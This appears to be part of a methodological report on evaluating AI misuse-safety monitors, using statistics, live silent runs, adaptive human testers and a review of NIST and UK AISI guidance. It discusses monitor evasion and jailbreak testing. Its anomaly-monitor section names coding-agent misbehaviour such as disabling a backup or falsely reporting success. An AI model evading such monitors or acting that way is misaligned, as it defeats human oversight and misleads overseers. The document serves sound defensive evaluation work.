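Next, a reviewer spends about an hour reading the 22 public prompts on which A and B disagree. As in the earlier example, the reviewer finds that three of the 14 that A wins are harmless. Five of the remaining 11 are versions of one jailbreak. If those five count as one attack, A wins on seven attacks and B on eight, so A loses its published lead.

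Reading the prompts on which the monitors disagree corrects the comparison but not the detection rates, because prompts that both monitors flagged or both missed may also be mislabelled. The reviewer therefore spends another day checking the labels of a random 200 of the remaining prompts. Some labels will still be doubtful. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) warns against removing such cases from the test data, so the company keeps them and calculates the scores with each possible label.

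Arp and colleagues also show how much an accidental clue can inflate a detector's results. They trained the malware detector DREBIN on benign apps from Google's store and malicious apps from Chinese stores, and it caught 96.4% of the malware. When both kinds came from Google's store, it caught 84.6%, though its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. One of the five features that best identified benign apps was the web address of Google's store. The company can look for similar clues by checking whether a prompt's length or source alone separates the attacks from the benign prompts.

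### A threshold from separate benign traffic

The company sets each monitor's threshold on 20,000 of last month's conversations, one per customer. Reviewers read the highest-scoring conversations and remove any that show misuse. The threshold is the score that 20 of the remaining conversations reach. With this sample size, the true false-alarm rate will probably lie between 0.06% and 0.15%. With only 1,000, the threshold would depend on a single conversation.

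A separate check on fresh benign cases shows whether the threshold works. If a monitor's true false-alarm rate were 0.1%, the chance of no false alarms in 3,000 independent cases would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if a monitor raises none in 3,000 cases, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is about 0.1%. After n cases without a false alarm, this bound is roughly 3/n. For 3,000 cases, the upper end of the two-sided 95% Wilson interval would be 0.13%.

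A monitor is unlikely to pass this check unless its false-alarm rate is far below the budget. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05% would have no false alarms in 3,000 cases only 22% of the time. The table gives the approximate number of independent cases needed for several aims. The numbers in the last three rows give an 80% chance of a significant result.

| Aim | Cases needed |
|---|---|
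| False-alarm rate below 1%, if the monitor raises none | 300 benign |
| False-alarm rate below 0.1%, if it raises none | 3,000 benign |
| False-alarm rate below 0.1%, if it raises two | 6,300 benign |
| False-alarm rate below 0.1%, if it raises five | 10,500 benign |
| False-alarm rate below 0.01%, if it raises none | 30,000 benign |
| Detection rate near 90%, to within 5 points | 140 attacks |
| Detection rate near 60%, to within 5 points | 370 attacks |
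| A 10-point lead, if the monitors disagree on 20% of attacks | 160 attacks |
| A 5-point lead, if they disagree on 15% | 470 attacks |
| A 3-point lead, if they disagree on 11% | 960 attacks |

### Comparison at equal false-alarm rates

The company now reruns the public attacks at the new thresholds, which takes a few hours. A catches 120 of the 197 attacks (61%) and B catches 132 (67%). B catches 28 that A misses, and A catches 16 that B misses, so McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.1. This is weak evidence that B is better, and near-duplicates among the attacks weaken it further. But the rerun does show that A's three-point lead at a 1% false-alarm rate was a poor guide to detection at 0.1%.

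A simple baseline is worth adding here because it takes very little work. Arp and colleagues re-examined VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for security flaws in source code, and found that a simple linear classifier did better on the same dataset. In this example, a classifier that only counts words catches 38% of the attacks. If it had caught close to 67%, the company would have had little reason to pay for either monitor.

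### Datasets, attack families and periods left out

The 197 attacks come from four public datasets, and both vendors trained on other prompts from all four. The company asks each vendor for copies of its monitor trained without certain data, and uses the same 20,000 conversations to reset each copy's threshold. Without that reset, a change in the scale of the scores could be mistaken for a drop in the monitor's ability to detect attacks.

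| What the vendor left out of training | Attacks tested | A detects | B detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 197 | 61% | 67% |
| The dataset each attack came from | 197 | 46% | 58% |
| The attack family each attack belongs to | 197 | 33% | 45% |
| Everything after a cutoff date, with later attacks as the test | 80 | 49% | 59% |

A's score drops more than B's when the training data include nothing from the attack's source, so A's public score probably depended more on familiarity with these datasets. Both monitors miss more than half of the attacks from families they have not seen.

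With four datasets, five families and one cutoff date, each vendor has to train ten extra copies of its monitor. That may take minutes for a probe but could cost thousands of dollars for a large guard model, and many vendors would refuse. If a vendor refuses, the buyer can ask when training ended and test the finished product only on attacks that first appeared after that date.

### A private set that changes

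The company pays outside writers for 500 new attacks that resemble what its own customers might attempt. Each attack must use a separate idea, because 500 versions of ten ideas would provide far fewer independent cases. At half an hour per attack, the work takes 250 hours.

B catches 300 of the 500 (60%) and A catches 265 (53%). B alone catches 70 and A alone catches 35, so p is about 0.001 and the 95% interval for B's lead runs from 3 to 11 points. Under its rule, the company chooses B because a five-point lead for A is no longer plausible. The later steps test whether B is good enough to deploy.

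A private test set stops being private if the company sends it to a monitor on the vendor's servers, because the vendor can store the prompts. The company can avoid this by running both monitors on its own machines. A neutral host could also run monitors on its machines for many buyers. NIST, the US standards agency, has a new programme that tests AI models on data it keeps private to rule out contamination. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will initially focus on models that process both images and text, so it does not yet offer buyers of monitors a ready-made test.

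Attacks go out of date even if they never leak, so the company replaces a third of the set every three months. At each change, it runs B on both the old and new versions to tell whether a lower score comes from a worse monitor or from harder prompts.

### A silent run and the cases nobody flags

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) points out that controlled tests before release cannot account for the conditions of real use. The company therefore has monitors A and B score a million live conversations over five days without blocking anything, while its existing safeguards stay on. Reviewers check every flag without knowing which monitor raised it.

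| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse flagged | 120 | 150 |
| False alarms | 1,300 | 990 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.13% | 0.099% |
| Precision | 8.5% | 13.2% |
| Flags per day | 284 | 228 |

Only B stays within the reviewers' limit of 240 flags a day. The two detection rates are unknown, because nobody knows how much misuse neither monitor caught. But both rates have the same denominator, the total misuse in the million conversations, so B's detection rate is 150/120, or 1.25, times A's. B also raised fewer false alarms, so a looser threshold cannot explain its higher detection rate.

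To estimate the rates themselves, reviewers also have to read a random sample of conversations that neither monitor flagged. Misuse is so rare among these that a simple random sample would probably contain almost none. It is more efficient to divide the unflagged conversations into groups by score and sample the high-scoring group more heavily. The estimated number of missed cases is then

M = Σₕ Nₕ · xₕ / mₕ

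where Nₕ is the number of unflagged conversations in group h, mₕ the number that reviewers read and xₕ the number of those that are misuse. The detection rate for B is

D = (misuse that B flagged) / (misuse that either monitor flagged + M)

Monitors A and B together flagged 180 cases of misuse. Both flagged 90, B alone flagged 60 and A alone flagged 30. Reviewers read 2,000 of the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations and found 12 cases, which implies about 60 among the 10,000. They also read 3,000 of the other 988,000 unflagged conversations and found none. The estimated total is 180 + 60 = 240 cases, which gives B a detection rate of 63% and A a rate of 50%.

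These estimates could be much too high. Finding no misuse in 3,000 conversations puts an upper bound of 0.1% on the misuse rate, and 0.1% of 988,000 conversations is about 990 missed cases. B's detection rate could then be as low as 150/1,230, or 12%. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would require reading 30,000 conversations. The silent run is therefore useful for comparing two monitors and measuring their false alarms, but it measures detection poorly when misuse is rare.

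Estimating the total from the overlap between the monitors takes less work than sampling, but the result tends to be too low because monitors often miss the same disguised requests. The estimate assumes that they miss cases independently. Here it gives a total of 120 · 150/90 = 200, with only 20 cases that neither caught, and the sample has already shown that this is too low.

Reviewers need about 170 hours for the flags and more than 400 for the unflagged sample. A language model could do some of this reading, but the company would have to check its labels against human judgements on a representative sample. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends this check for automated grading in general. The company also needs permission to read customers' conversations, and should act at once on any serious misuse it finds.

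### Testers who adapt

The monitors blocked nothing during the silent run, so nobody could react to them. The company therefore hires 20 experienced testers to attack the chatbot for ten hours with A on and ten hours with B on, in random order. A tester succeeds by getting a harmful answer that the monitor fails to stop. Because the same people attack both monitors, neither looks worse just because it faced a stronger team.

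Fifteen testers beat A and twelve beat B. Five beat only A and two beat only B, so p is 0.45, and the trial can't establish which monitor is harder to evade. It does show that skilled people can often get past B, since the 95% interval for B's failure rate runs from 39% to 78%. At $150 an hour, the trial costs $60,000.

The company buys B because it caught more of the private attacks and more live misuse, at a false-alarm rate the reviewers can handle. Since more than half the testers beat B, the company also suspends repeatedly flagged accounts and plans to retest the whole system after each major update. It should send the testers' successful attacks to B's developers but not simply add them to the private set, because prompts refined against B would put B at a disadvantage in its next comparison with a rival.

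### What changes for anomaly monitors

An anomaly monitor should learn only from normal runs, so its developers must not use the test anomalies to choose settings. If they need anomalies to choose a layer or scoring rule, they should use some kinds for development and reserve others for the test. For a coding agent, they might choose settings using runs where the agent opens password folders, then test the monitor on runs where the agent disables a backup or falsely reports success.

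In such a test, the number of kinds of anomaly limits the conclusions more than the number of runs. If a monitor catches every run from ten new kinds, the 95% lower bound on the share of kinds it can catch is 74%, however many runs there are of each. Even this bound assumes that the ten kinds are a random sample of everything that could go wrong, which they can't be.

Ordinary traces may contain undetected anomalies, so someone should read the highest-scoring ones before the monitor is trained on them. Normal test runs should be later than the training runs, and the threshold should cap false alarms per run. Seeing no false alarms in 300 harmless runs would be enough to check a 1% cap. Evaluators should report how many flags were on harmful runs, how many were on harmless novelties, and how many came inside the harm window.

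Each new version of the agent's model requires new normal data. The evaluator first looks for recurring misbehavior in a sample of the traces that the old monitor flags, then refits the monitor and resets the threshold on traces that weren't used to fit it. The test anomalies must also come from the new version. If the normal runs are new and the anomalous runs are old, a monitor can get a high score by telling the versions apart. For a team that updates its model every month, repeating this process may take more work than building the monitor.

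### Pitfalls in earlier security research

Most of these precautions are familiar in computer security, but published work often omits them. Arp and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2022, describe ten pitfalls:

- unrepresentative data
- inaccurate labels
- training with information that would not be available in practice, which they call data snooping
- accidental clues
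- tuning on the test set
- poor baselines
- unsuitable measures
- neglect of the base rate
- testing only in the laboratory
- ignoring attackers who target the detector itself

They looked for these pitfalls in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences over ten years. Two researchers assessed each paper independently, and a third helped settle disputes. Unrepresentative data affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and data snooping affected 73%. Every paper had at least three pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 22% of the instances. The 30 papers were chosen as examples, not at random, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. All 49 authors who answered a survey about the findings agreed that their own paper might have at least one pitfall.

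Arp and colleagues recommend most of what the company did, including separate data for setting thresholds and tests against attackers who adapt, but they give no sample sizes, no paired test for comparing two detectors and no way to estimate missed cases on live traffic.

### Official guidance on safeguards and benchmarks

The closest official guidance is *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released on February 4, 2025. UK AISI's summary post, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, sets out five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and who might attack them, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether all this is sufficient. The evidence can include red-teaming and tests on existing datasets, and outsiders should collect or check it.

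This covers the whole set of safeguards, including limits on who gets access, whereas the protocol above tests only the monitor. But the post does not mention false alarms or how to choose between two monitors, so a developer could follow its five steps and still deploy a monitor that blocks too many harmless requests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) builds on the five steps by working through an argument that safeguards keep the risk below a stated level. It does this because red-teaming results are hard to connect to real decisions.

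NIST's guidance on benchmarks for language models, AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, has three parts, on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST announced it on January 30, 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, as an initial public draft open for comment until March 31. The International Network still cited the draft in July.

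Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft as saying that it focuses on what models can do, though many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness. The Princeton researchers want the draft to treat repeated runs as essential. They ran each task five times and found that an agent often succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next. Monitors built on language models can vary in the same way, so evaluators should report how often a monitor changes its verdict on the same case. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), by The Box Commons, a small standards organisation, objects that the draft does not discuss how often to repeat an evaluation.

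Automated benchmarks cannot replace a trial on live traffic. NIST addresses such trials in a separate report, AI 800-4 (Rao and colleagues, March 2026), which draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It lists gaps and open questions, and concludes that validated methods for measuring deployed systems are only beginning to emerge. The report therefore supports the case for a silent run but does not explain how to do one.

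The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, released a document in July 2026 that builds on NIST's draft. The document advises evaluators to check whether a test has enough items and to keep some of them private. It excludes tests of safeguards, evaluations of agents and the interpretation of results, so someone evaluating a monitor can use its methods but will need other sources for most of the steps above.

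### What a published result should report

The right-hand column shows how the company might report its results for B.

| Item | Monitor B |
|---|---|
| Purpose and unit | Harmful requests, counted by conversation |
| Version and training | Version number, end date of training and public datasets used |
| Labels and duplicates | All disagreements and 200 other prompts checked by hand; near-duplicates grouped |
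| Threshold | Set on 20,000 of the company's own conversations, for a 0.1% false-alarm rate |
| False alarms | 990 in a million live conversations (0.099%) |
| Detection | 60% of 500 private attacks (95% interval 56–64%) |
| Comparison | 7 points ahead of A (3–11); B alone caught 70 attacks, A alone 35 |
| Unfamiliar attacks | 58% with the dataset left out, 45% with the family left out, 59% on later attacks |
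| Missed live misuse | About 90 cases (30 that A flagged and an estimated 60 near the threshold), and up to 990 more elsewhere |
| Adaptive testing | 12 of 20 testers succeeded within ten hours |

The evaluator should also release each monitor's verdict on every public prompt, so that others can correct labels and repeat the paired test.

### A reduced version for public data

A research team without customers or a budget for testers can still do the following in a week or two.

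1. Choose a false-alarm rate that a plausible user could afford, and write it down before running anything.
2. Group near-duplicates, and read every prompt on which the monitors disagree.
3. Set the thresholds on one collection of real users' conversations, such as WildChat, and measure false alarms on another, such as LMSYS-Chat-1M.
4. Compare detection on the same attacks with McNemar's test, and report each attack family separately.
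5. Leave out whole datasets and families if the team can retrain the monitors. If it can't, use attacks that appeared after their training ended.
6. Spend a day or two trying to evade each monitor, and publish what worked.

If the WildChat thresholds happened to give the same verdicts as the company's, the team would find that B caught 67% of the public attacks and A caught 61% (p ≈ 0.1). The team could then report that B did somewhat better on these attacks, though the difference might be due to chance. These results would not tell a buyer how many false alarms either monitor would raise on the buyer's own traffic.
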